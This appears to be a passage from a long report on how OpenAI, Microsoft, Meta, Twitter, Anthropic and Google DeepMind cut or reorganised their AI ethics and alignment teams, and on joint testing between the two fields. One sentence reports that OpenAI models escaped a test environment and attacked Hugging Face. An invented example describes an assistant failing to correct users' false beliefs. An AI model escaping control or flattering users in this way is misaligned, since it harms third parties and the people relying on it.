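In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever, a board member, took part, though Hao told Hendrix that nobody outside knew whether he had started it. Altman returned within days, after employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Daniel Kokotajlo, then an OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that his worries about the company's culture had begun earlier, but that the removal of three board members focused on AGI safety "sort of sealed" the matter.

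The crisis is another possible explanation for what happened to Superalignment. One of the team's leaders had helped to fire the chief executive, which probably hurt the team when it needed favours. Even a company under no commercial pressure might have treated such a team coldly.

Both leaders left in May 2024. *OpenAI: Exodus*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces Sutskever's warm parting exchange with Altman. Leike wrote bluntly that products had pushed safety into the background, and that disagreements over the team's resources and its say in the company's work had brought him to a "breaking point", as Palazzolo reported for The Information. Altman thanked him and agreed that OpenAI had more to do on safety. The research division absorbed the team's remaining staff.

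OpenAI said it was moving these researchers into other teams instead of keeping them in a separate one. The Information reported that some people in the industry defended the idea, and Google had given much the same reason a month earlier for moving its responsible-AI researchers into DeepMind. But a team absorbed this way loses its own budget, and Leike had left partly because he could not get enough resources even with a separate team and a public promise.

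Critics also disliked who was on the Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI set up to advise its board. Altman was one of the four members, and the other three came from that same eight-person board.

Kokotajlo estimated that by August 2024 about 16 people worked on AGI safety at OpenAI, down from around 30, though he could not speak for everyone who had left. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of AGI, and that this had a "chilling effect". Gebru had lost her job at Google after a dispute over a paper on present harms. If Kokotajlo is right, AI companies can also resist research on catastrophic risk when it threatens their message.

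### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded AGI Readiness, a team that studied whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. Its work was closer to policy research than to alignment. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left at the same time. Rosie Campbell, another member, testified about the team in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said the company had been focused on research when she joined in 2021 but had turned towards products, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, a TechCrunch report on the trial. Campbell was giving evidence in a case against her former employer, but her account fits what Leike wrote two years before the trial.

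OpenAI next disbanded its Mission Alignment team, in February 2026. The name suggests alignment work, and *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) opens with OpenAI's description of a team that kept its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". But Ftrain quotes a different opening to the same TechCrunch article, in which the team's job was to explain OpenAI's mission to the public and its own employees.

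Under the second description, Mission Alignment was a communications team. It had only six or seven members, whom OpenAI moved to other jobs. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Counting its closure as a loss equal to Superalignment's would exaggerate the damage to alignment research, though closing the group that explained the company's mission still cut spending on work other than products.

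### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* reports that the decision came just days after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

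OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI preparedness team* that nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job, although Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* refers to "staff cuts". The two accounts disagree about whether several specialists with the same boss still count as a team.

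Preparedness previously had its own leader, Dylan Scandinaro, who came from Anthropic in February. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, an Italian report on the dispute, says he stayed at OpenAI to focus on AI that improves itself. So the company kept the expertise but no longer has a leader whose only job is to bring it together. Constantin concludes that no single team now has a complete view.

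This could matter when one risk depends on another. Suppose the biology specialist finds that a model can plan an attack but cannot obtain the materials, while the cybersecurity specialist finds that it can break into a supplier's ordering system. Each result might look tolerable alone. Jain could notice the connection, since both specialists report to her, but she also manages the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

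OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework depends on somebody making that judgement. If a model reaches the "Critical" level of risk, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards (Fortune, 2026). The framework is a voluntary commitment, though European law requires leading AI companies to have a policy of this kind. Some experts thought the attack on Hugging Face meant that OpenAI's models might already have passed the limit, so it was a bad time to leave any doubt about who was in charge of checking.

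The reported motive for the change was commercial. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had told employees to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. OpenAI also had reason to worry about Anthropic, whose annual revenue had reached $47 billion by May. ETV Bharat put OpenAI's at about $40 billion in August. Engadget notes that OpenAI had also dropped Sora, its video-generation app. Preparedness was probably not a special target, since the company was willing to cut even a well-known product.

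### Hitzig and Bakalar

People concerned with present harms were also leaving. Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned in February 2026 as the company began testing ads in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, she wrote that users had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and religious beliefs. She feared that advertising based on this information could manipulate people in ways nobody yet knew how to prevent.

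Hitzig's objection concerned a chatbot doing what the company built it to do, such as steering a frightened patient towards an advertiser's product, rather than a future machine with goals of its own.

Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, had left by 11 August after less than a year in the job. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*, she was the company's only dedicated ethicist. Other staff worked on present harms without having "ethics" in their titles, so her departure did not end that work. One ethicist could hardly have examined every product of a company that size. It is unclear from her resignation alone whether management wanted her to stay.

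Achiam also left that summer, as did Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, and Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, left too. Because so many senior people left, including two in commercial roles, the departures of Bakalar and Heidecke are weak evidence of a campaign against either ethics or alignment teams.

### Who gained?

When Superalignment closed in 2024, no ethics team received its computing power or its posts, as far as anyone has reported. Fortune described the newcomers at the time as people with backgrounds in products, sales and marketing. In the summer of 2026, the head of ethics left and Preparedness lost its separate leader within weeks of each other, and neither loss visibly helped the other side. The evidence from after the 2023 reorganisation fits a common cause for both sides' losses better than it fits one side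 gaining at the other's expense.

The two sides did not lose equally, however. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, told the court in May 2026 that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI. techyes' *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a copy of The Verge's trial coverage, lists the teams he described: Safety Systems, Preparedness, alignment, model policy and others that carried out investigations. The list includes no ethics team. Kolter also said that some of the research from Superalignment and AGI Readiness continued elsewhere in the company.

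Kolter sits on the board of the company he was defending, and his figure is hard to reconcile with Olson's count. She counted 119 people at Anthropic and only 254 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI combined. Either her search missed many people or Kolter used a broader definition. But his testimony is a useful correction to Tech Brew's statement that OpenAI had "closed most of its safety teams", because a company can close a team without removing its staff.

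Kolter's committee could also delay model releases, and he testified that it had formally done so, techyes reports. Most ethics and alignment teams lack that power, but a team that could persuade the committee might stop a launch without a veto of its own.

Concern about catastrophic risk could still delay OpenAI's work. In August 2026 the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller ones, according to a statement that Zvi reproduces. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI does not seem to have held back anything as valuable over a present harm such as the manipulation Hitzig feared. But the hold came after OpenAI's models had attacked a real company, so it was a response to a harm that had already happened as well as to fear of future disasters.

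## What happened at Microsoft, Meta and Twitter, which cut their ethics teams?

Between September 2022 and November 2023, Microsoft, Twitter and Meta closed or broke up four ethics teams. Amazon also laid off the ethical AI unit at Twitch, its streaming service. These cuts affected dozens of the tens of thousands of people whom technology companies laid off at the time, according to Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*.

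Microsoft, Meta and Twitter are a useful comparison with Google and OpenAI because they seem to have had little or no alignment staff when they cut their ethics teams, so those teams probably didn't lose their budgets to alignment teams. The evidence that there was no alignment team is better for Twitter than for Microsoft or Meta.

### Twitter

In 2021 Twitter set up a team to look for unintended harm and bias in its algorithms. It was called Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability, or META, and was unrelated to the company Meta. The team's leader, Rumman Chowdhury, had joined Twitter when it bought her start-up, which helped companies manage the risks of AI.

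The team found evidence of racial bias in a program that chose which part of a photograph to show in a preview, and Twitter stopped using the program. Twitter also ran a bug bounty for bias in the program. According to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, the winning entry showed that the program preferred slim, young faces with light or warm skin. Other entrants found that it disadvantaged people with white or grey hair and favoured English over Arabic script.

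Twitter published a study of its own political bias. In six of the seven countries examined, its algorithm amplified tweets from right-wing politicians more than those from left-wing politicians. The researchers couldn't say why, but right-wing politicians may have written tweets that attracted more comments, which the algorithm then promoted.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, and layoffs began on the evening of 3 November. Gizmodo (2022) reported that Kristian Lum, a member of the ethics team, wrote that Twitter had dismissed everyone on the team except one person. Gizmodo found posts from about half a dozen team members but gave no figure for the whole team. Twitter's email to employees said the layoffs would put the company "on a healthy path", and Twitter did not immediately answer Gizmodo's questions about the ethics team.

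Twitter reportedly dismissed about half its staff, but its ethics team lost almost everyone. Musk's wish to save money does not explain that difference. If Twitter had picked people at random, a team of ten would have had about a 1% chance of losing nine or more. Somebody evidently decided that the company could do without this kind of work. Twitter also dismissed its whole human rights team, which had investigated abuse of journalists and political dissidents.

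Chowdhury thought ideology had something to do with it. The Berkman Klein Center (2023) quotes her complaint that people mistook scientific work on ethics for part of a "woke liberal agenda". She was guessing at other people's motives. Her team had hurried to publish its studies before Musk arrived. "We knew the runway would shut down when the Elon jumbo jet landed," a former member told Wired, as quoted by Business Insider. Former employees also said that the team had been working on new research into political bias. Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, notes that this research could have helped social networks avoid unfairly penalising particular viewpoints. Musk might have found it useful, since he complained about censorship.

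Twitter ran a social network and was not trying to build advanced general-purpose AI, and the reports of the layoffs mention no alignment team. Nobody has reported that Musk spent the savings on alignment at Twitter. The best argument for some kind of rivalry is that he worried about catastrophic risk and signed the pause letter a few months after the layoffs. But by March 2023 he was also reportedly recruiting people to build a competitor to ChatGPT.

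### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. It belonged to a group that researched and built AI services, according to *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad*, so it was close to the people whose work it was meant to improve. The team invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harm a product might do while they could still change it.

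A reorganisation in October 2022 left the team with about seven people, and most of the others moved to different jobs at Microsoft. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes a recording of the meeting at which John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, explained the change. He said the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were putting "very very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly.

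One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider because of the harm Microsoft's products had already done to society. "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," he replied. He promised that the team was not going away but "evolving", and that individual product teams would take on more of its work. On 6 March 2023, he told the remaining members on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

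The recording is better evidence of motive than most of what is known about these cuts, because Montgomery was talking to his own staff, not to the press. In it, he blamed the hurry to release products. The October reorganisation came before ChatGPT's release, so Microsoft was rushing before anybody knew how popular the chatbot would be.

The money involved makes his explanation believable. Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. At that rate, a week's delay in winning one point would cost about $38 million. If seven ethics workers cost $300,000 each, an invented but generous figure, the team cost $2.1 million a year. Microsoft could have lost far more from a short delay than it saved in salaries.

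It is harder to say that Microsoft had no alignment staff. Platformer says that three groups at the company still worked on the risks of AI, but the only one it names, the Office of Responsible AI, wrote rules. Microsoft had also invested $11 billion in OpenAI, which employed alignment researchers, so it was indirectly paying for some alignment work. But Montgomery's account was about getting OpenAI's models into products. There is no sign that Microsoft dismissed its ethics team to pay for OpenAI's alignment research, and seven salaries would have added very little to that research budget.

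### What the Office of Responsible AI could not replace

The Office of Responsible AI, which sets Microsoft's principles and rules for AI, survived the cuts. The Ethics and Society team helped designers apply those principles and rules. A former member told Platformer that colleagues would read the office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies." The team showed them how, and wrote rules where none existed.

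Microsoft's ethics team worked on Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Team members found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could produce images almost indistinguishable from that artist's own work. They warned in a memo that this could hurt artists' income and Microsoft's reputation. They also questioned OpenAI's decision to give users full ownership of images that might copy somebody else's. They suggested that Microsoft either block the names of living artists or offer an artist's real work for sale when a user searched for the name.

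Somebody following a general rule, such as treating people fairly, might never think to test artists' names. Even after finding the problem, a designer would still have to work out what to change. When a company closes the team that does this work but keeps the office that writes the rules, fewer people have the time and skill to turn those rules into tests and design changes.

Employees say that Microsoft adopted neither remedy and launched the tool in test countries anyway. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made other changes. Either way, the team seems to have had no power to hold the product back, so Microsoft lost only its advice by closing it.

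Microsoft said in its defence that it had spent years building ethics work into its product teams. It told Bove that "hundreds" of its employees worked on AI ethics, including those in the Office of Responsible AI. Specialists on a product team can hear about a design early, but they may not hear what colleagues on other products have found. Suppose a program for making slides uses the same model as the image tool. A specialist who works only on the image tool and discovers the problem with artists' names may not know that the other product exists, but a central team could check both.

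In TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*, the industry analyst Kashyap Kompella recommends involving ethics specialists in product development while keeping a separate layer of oversight for risk, law and compliance. Microsoft nominally had both, but a headcount of "hundreds" doesn't show whether the specialists in product teams had enough time and independence to do what the closed team had done.

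### Meta

Meta broke up two ethics teams, which news reports sometimes confuse. Margaret Stewart, a vice-president, founded one of them, Responsible Innovation, in 2018 to find possible harms in anything the company built. Its roughly two dozen members included engineers and ethics experts, and they consulted users, academics and privacy specialists. According to PC Gamer, for example, they advised Facebook Dating not to let people filter possible partners by race.

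Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. It said it remained committed to the team's goals but thought teams devoted to specific issues would work better than one general team, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*. Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, attributes the decision to cost-cutting. Meta had just reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and its shares had lost more than half their value that year. The company expected to give most of the team other jobs but did not guarantee that everyone would get one. In March 2023 it said most of them were still at Meta and worked directly with product teams.

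Meta's cost-cutting went beyond ethics and reached research teams that never told anyone to delay a product. VentureBeat reported that the 11,000 people the company laid off in November 2022 included an entire 50-person machine-learning research team called Probability. Seventeen of its members had worked on AI for designing chips and on compilers, which turn programmers' code into instructions for a machine.

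Meta's other ethics team, Responsible AI, which tried to reduce bias in the company's models, declined more slowly. It began in 2020 with 30 people, grew to nearly 40 and then shrank to about 25, according to Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, a partly machine-written summary of Business Insider's reporting. The team published more than 20 "system cards" explaining how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show people.

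In June 2022, Meta broke up the central AI organisation that had started Responsible AI (Meta, 2022). The Responsible AI team then reported to Social Impact, which made tools to help non-profits use Meta's social network, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*. The team also began to focus on compliance. One insider described the new question as how to "make sure we don't break any laws or get sued again". Jerome Pesenti, who had run the central organisation, called this shift reasonable.

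Compliance teams are useful, but they mainly check whether something is legal. An ethics team could give the advice against a race filter even if the company's lawyers had no objection. Michael Bennett of Northeastern University suggested to TechTarget that Meta might have expected new regulation to make legal compliance more pressing than advice from its own ethicists.

Meta split up what remained of Responsible AI in November 2023. Most of its members went to generative AI, the division that built chatbots and image tools, and some went to AI infrastructure. Kaur (2023), in *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups*, reported that Meta said it wanted them closer to the development of core products. Eight months earlier, the company had told Bove that its responsible-AI staff already worked more closely with product designers after the 2022 reorganisation, so it is unclear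 why it had to break up the team for much the same purpose.

ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* mainly blames the race to build generative AI. That is plausible for 2023, when Meta was trying to catch up with Microsoft and Google, but less so for Responsible Innovation, which Meta closed more than two months before ChatGPT came out. ITPro also reports that a restructuring earlier in 2023 had already left Responsible AI a "shell of a team", with little autonomy and too much bureaucracy.

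Meta may not have had an alignment team that could have gained from these changes. In the 2022 reorganisation, it assigned new managers to groups for responsible AI, product AI, augmented reality and fundamental research, but not to an alignment group. Some fundamental researchers may have studied alignment without a team of their own. By late 2023 Meta also had a chatbot, so somebody was training its models to follow instructions, which overlaps with alignment. But most of the Responsible AI staff went to the group building generative AI products.

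### Superintelligence groups and the remaining ethics staff

The comparison becomes less useful from 2025, when Meta and Microsoft began openly trying to build AI more capable than people. In May 2025 Meta split its main AI staff into a products team and an "AGI Foundations" team, and kept its fundamental research unit separate. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reports that the company hoped smaller teams would develop products faster. That summer Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI.

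Meta cut 600 AI jobs in October while hiring other AI staff (Nusca, 2025, *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more*). People can lose AI jobs even when a company's AI work is growing, so a job cut at Meta is not by itself a sign of hostility to ethics or alignment.

Microsoft announced its own superintelligence team in November 2025, led by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. He called the team's aim "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays under human control. That is an alignment goal, but it does not show how many people work on it or how many processors they can use. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a similar goal and still ran short of processors.

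Neither Meta nor Microsoft appears to have published the number of alignment researchers in its superintelligence group, and Olson's count did not include either company. Twitter, now called X, merged in 2025 with xAI, Musk's AI company. Nobody seems to have reported that X replaced the ethics team it cut.

Microsoft's ethics staff are easier to find than Meta's, since the company has an Office of Responsible AI and the FATE research group. The members of Meta's two ethics teams went to other groups, and there seems to be no public count of how many still do ethics work. If Meta moved money from that work to alignment, outsiders probably couldn't tell.

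## Can one company do both kinds of work together?

Anthropic first focused on alignment. Its founders had left OpenAI over catastrophic risk, and staff who work on present harms joined later. Two teams now work on those harms. Societal Impacts studies how people use Anthropic's model, Claude, and how it affects them. Safeguards tries to stop dangerous or abusive uses.

### Nine people and a tool called Clio

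Anthropic's Societal Impacts team started with one person, Deep Ganguli, recruited from Stanford by the co-founder Jack Clark. Field (2025) profiled the team for The Verge in *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*. It had only nine members then, in a company of more than 2,000, but she found no direct equivalent at OpenAI or Meta. The team has studied discrimination, elections, persuasion and the economy. Ganguli says his job is to find "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have reasons to keep quiet, and to tell both Anthropic's managers and the public.

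Anthropic does not seem to have published headcounts for Safeguards or for its alignment team, which works on keeping future models "helpful, honest, and harmless", according to Anthropic's *Alignment* page. The only direct comparison is a crude count of posts. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page lists 51 by the alignment team, 25 by Societal Impacts, and 35 by a team that studies how models work internally, which is also alignment research. This count is weak evidence of how many people each team employs.

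Clio, a tool for studying how people use Claude, is the best example of what the small team can do. Before Claude's launch in March 2023, the researchers had to guess what people would ask it. Soon millions were using it, and reading their conversations would have invaded their privacy. Clio has a language model summarise each conversation without personal details, then groups similar summaries and labels each group. The researchers see topics such as web development or dream interpretation, and roughly how common each one is.

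Two members of Societal Impacts, Miles McCain and Alex Tamkin, used Clio with the Safeguards team to check Anthropic's monitoring. They found people generating explicit sexual stories and a network of bots using the free version of Claude to write spam designed to rank high in search results. Anthropic's automatic filters had missed the network. A single request for a paragraph of advertising looks innocent, so this kind of abuse is easier to spot across many conversations. Anthropic published the findings and stepped up its detection of coordinated misuse.

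From this work, Societal Impacts got a publishable result about a weakness in Anthropic's own product, and Safeguards learned what its filters were missing. Similarly, for elections, Societal Impacts built and ran the tests, and the safety staff used the results to set their priorities. Anthropic has since used its privacy-preserving tool to study how much freedom people give AI agents and whether the agents' actions are risky, a question closer to alignment.

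But Clio can't show what happens outside the conversation. If Claude encourages a lonely user to depend on it, Clio may show that exchange but not what happens to the user's friendships. Field reported that the team would prioritize the emotional side of chatbot use for the next six months and add interviews and surveys.

That subject will test the team's freedom more than spam did. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), Anthropic admits in the filing that the effects of regular use on mental health and social behaviour "are not yet fully understood". Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the admission does not show that Anthropic will pay for the research. The article also reports that Anthropic describes individual users in the filing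 as a way to win business customers, because people who like Claude at home ask for it at work. A finding that Claude harms its most enthusiastic individual users would therefore also threaten sales to their employers.

### Whom the team can reach

At the time of Field's visit, Ganguli was meeting Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, once a month but did not talk regularly to Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Amodei once wrote to suggest that somebody study the economic effects of AI, unaware that the team was already planning to. Ganguli said that in four years he had never felt unsupported by the leadership.

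Anthropic's public relations staff stayed with Field throughout her visit, so the researchers' praise for management is weak evidence. Their complaints are more informative because they made them in front of the same staff. Most said they lacked time and resources, and the team largely wanted Anthropic to use its research more in Claude and other products. Ethics staff elsewhere had told Ali and colleagues much the same.

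The reporting line changed on 11 March 2026, when Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The institute combines Societal Impacts with the company's economists and the Frontier Red Team, which tests how dangerous Claude's abilities could become. Clark runs it as head of public benefit. The Decoder reported an initial staff of around 30.

Clark is a promising boss for Societal Impacts because he hired its founder and, in 2022, criticised people on his own side for minimising present harms. Anthropic also recruited Zoë Hitzig, who had resigned from OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT, to connect its economic research to the training of its models. The institute is separate from the Public Policy team, which has its own head, whereas Google moved its responsibility staff into the division that lobbies governments.

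However, the alignment team is not one of the three groups in the institute. A main purpose of the institute is to tell the world what Anthropic is learning, and a team with that purpose can do well while having little effect on Claude. Societal Impacts now says that it uses its findings to change Claude's behaviour, as its members had wanted, but Anthropic has not said how often this happens. It also does not seem to have said which executive Safeguards reports to.

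### What Mrinank Sharma said

One researcher at Anthropic could work on both present harms and catastrophic risk. Mrinank Sharma had led the company's Safeguards Research Team since it was formed in early 2025, according to Landymore in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. He had studied why chatbots flatter their users and how AI assistants could "make us less human". He had also built defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and written an early "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

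He resigned on 9 February 2026 with a public letter, in which he wrote that the "world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises. He warned that humanity's wisdom must grow "in equal measure" with its power to affect the world (Business Today, 2026). He said that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to put aside what mattered most, but also that he had enjoyed his time there.

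Sharma's letter is evidence that a senior safety researcher found it hard to act on his values at Anthropic, but we cannot tell from it whether joint work made this harder or easier. He did not name a product, a decision or a manager. He also did not accuse Anthropic of releasing an unsafe model or giving his team too few resources, or describe a fight between ethics and alignment researchers. Jan Leike had been much more specific when he left OpenAI.

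### Joint testing at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's researchers have tried to bring the two fields together through testing. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues argued that testing a model alone is not enough. They proposed three levels, which for false information would work like this:

- **Capability.** How often does the model state something false?
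- **Human interaction.** Do people who use it believe the falsehoods?
- **Systemic impact.** Does widespread use damage public trust or the supply of reliable news?

Most tests at the time stopped at the first level. A model that is rarely wrong could still do harm if people trust it too much to notice its mistakes, and an error-prone one might do little harm because nobody believes it.

A year later, Weidinger and other colleagues described DeepMind's own experience in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024). They reported that a common framework helped them organise a wide range of risks, and that people who develop theories of testing and people who run the tests learn from one another. They also found similar methods and institutions useful for both established and emerging harms, so they urged the research communities to work together. The paper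 is an insider account and does not compare DeepMind with a company that tested for the two kinds of harm separately. Google nonetheless moved the responsibility team out of DeepMind in 2026.

DeepMind has continued to draw on people who know both ethics and alignment. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the divide between the two fields, now lists Google DeepMind in London as a second affiliation. Her proposal for joint work is more detailed than most.

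### Bridging problems

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) recommend starting with "bridging problems", which are research problems that both fields already have. They leave aside whether the two communities can be friends or agree on philosophy.

To find them, the researchers collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. The ethics half consists of all 1,775 papers from the field's two main conferences, AIES and FAccT, since 2018. Safety research has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended an existing collection to 1,780 by adding papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Unlike the ethics half, the safety half therefore depends partly on whose websites they searched.

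They then drew up a list of risks for each field, 60 for ethics and 56 for safety. One of them read the titles and abstracts and marked which risks each paper addressed, using both lists. An ethics paper that matched a risk on the safety list counted as overlap, and the reverse. They highlight seven shared risks:

- AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain
- Wrong assumptions about what a system can do or is supposed to do
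- Unreliable benchmarks and results that others cannot reproduce
- Weak governance, including poor coordination between countries
- Training data of unknown origin or content
- Models that fail when conditions change
- Deliberate misuse

Nobody independently repeated this classification, but most of the overlaps are easy to believe. The speech recogniser in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was an early example of such an overlap.

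Papers that address both fields are much rarer than the overlap suggests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how much each paper discussed the other field and how much it combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengaged". Only 59 counted as "critical bridging", meaning they discussed the disagreements and built something that serves both sides. Another 72 put the two sets of concerns next to each other without much discussion, and 32 mainly attacked the other field. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be attacks, but only 1.48% of them were.

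The 95.4% figure does not show mass hostility, because it includes papers that simply have another subject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the other side, but under their scoring a paper on detecting faulty sensors could get that label just for leaving out discrimination. The scores are also less certain than they look. When the two researchers checked a sample, their agreement with the language model was moderate at best. It became substantial after they had read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement is not an independent check.

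None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with robustness, such as how well a model withstands deliberate attempts to break it, while about a fifth of the disengaged papers did. The two fields overlap mostly in discussions of values and governance, and seldom in the engineering that a company's teams have to do.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend joint work on five subjects: what tests can prove, how one safeguard interferes with another, who should have access to openly released models, what happens when many AI systems interact, and how public oversight could restrain a race between developers. The second is especially practical because methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups, as Weidinger and colleagues pointed out in 2021. If one team installs a toxicity filter and another measures the bias six months later, the company has to fix a product that customers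 already use.

### One shared problem: what does a test prove?

Both fields distrust the tests that companies base their claims on. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote an ethics paper's complaint that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. They also cite a safety paper on probes, which are tools meant to detect from a model's internal workings whether it treats a sentence as true. The paper found that a probe may instead detect whether the sentence contains a negation.

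In this invented example, a company says its assistant does not flatter people who are wrong. In its test, users state a false belief about their health, and the assistant corrects 95% of them. Half of the test messages come from fluent writers of English and half from people writing in a second language.

An ethics researcher would ask whether the assistant treats fluent writers and other writers equally well. She splits the results and finds that it corrects 97% of the fluent writers and 93% of the others. An alignment researcher would want to know whether the model has learned to be honest or only to recognise a test, so he hides the same false beliefs in long, friendly conversations. The overall correction rate falls from 95% to 85%.

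Each has found a moderate problem. When they combine their methods, they find a worse one:

| Share of false beliefs corrected | Short test question | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent writers | 97% | 93% |
| Second-language writers | 93% | 77% |
| Average | 95% | 85% |

In long conversations, the assistant fails to correct 23% of second-language writers, compared with 7% of fluent writers. The ethics researcher's test was too easy to reveal this gap, and the alignment researcher's average hid it. The two researchers could also ask users a week later whether they had acted on the false belief, which would be an evaluation at the human-interaction level of Weidinger and colleagues' scheme.

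The teams can cooperate in this way without merging. Their researchers need access to the same model and each other's test data, and enough time before the launch, but they could have different managers.

### Objections to merging the teams

Many ethics researchers would expect a merged team to work mainly on the better-funded side's questions. According to Bristow and colleagues, these researchers complain that companies which punished people for raising algorithmic harms now invest heavily in alignment concerns, or at least talk about them. Some alignment supporters deny that resources are unequal. The order of goals in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives the ethics researchers some reason to worry. The first of the five is to solve the technical problems of AI safety so that powerful AI causes no "severe, irreversible harms", and the fifth is to share the benefits of AI with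 everyone. The order may not reflect spending, but work on a biased hiring program would not fit easily under the first goal.

A company can reduce this danger by giving each side its own budget and letting it choose some of its own projects. Societal Impacts was free to choose projects when Field visited, since managers rarely assigned them, and it still built Clio, a tool that much of Anthropic uses. But Clio was useful to Safeguards from the start. A study that no other team at Anthropic had a use for would be a harder test of the team's freedom.

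A merged team also gives a manager a single budget line to cut. With two teams, closing one leaves the other to keep working on its own set of risks. But separate budgets did not save Superalignment or Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, so separation offers limited protection. A team may be better protected if other departments use its work, because they will object to losing it. Even then, a company can keep the team's tools and drop its researchers. Anthropic, for example, could use Clio to catch spammers every day and stop publishing inconvenient findings.

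Disagreements about values are the hardest to resolve. Bristow and colleagues say that alignment research mainly expresses utilitarian values, which favour the greatest total benefit, while ethics research gives priority to people who are already worse off. Suppose the company in the example can make only one repair, and each group of writers has 100,000 long conversations a month. The assistant currently fails to correct the writer in 7,000 of the fluent group's conversations and 23,000 of the second-language group's. Repair A would reduce these failures to 2,000 and 16,000, and Repair B to 7,000 and 12,000. Repair A would prevent more failures in total, 12,000 against 11,000, but Repair B would prevent more among second-language writers, whom the assistant serves worst, 11,000 against 7,000. The two researchers could therefore recommend different repairs even if they agreed on all the numbers.

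Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that some disagreements of this kind will and should remain, and that confrontation is sometimes more useful than bridging. By their figures, about a third of the bridging papers and about a third of the confrontational ones dealt with moral reasoning about what AI should do. In the bridging papers, researchers used alignment methods to give a model particular values, while researchers in the confrontational group doubted that anyone can combine the values of people who disagree into one target.

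Shared measurements at least show the company what it is choosing between. Anthropic once asked the public to help it choose, in a project with a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 randomly chosen Americans proposed and debated rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic changed some of its own rules after comparing them with the public's. That is fairer than leaving the whole decision to engineers, but Claude has users all over the world. In her first paper at Societal Impacts, Esin Durmus warned that a chatbot's opinions may not fairly represent views from different countries, and consulting only Americans does not solve that problem.

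## Did companies set the two sides against each other, or did both lose to products?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have shown that ethics and alignment staff can work together, so incompatible work does not explain the cuts at other companies. Four other explanations are possible, and each predicts something different.

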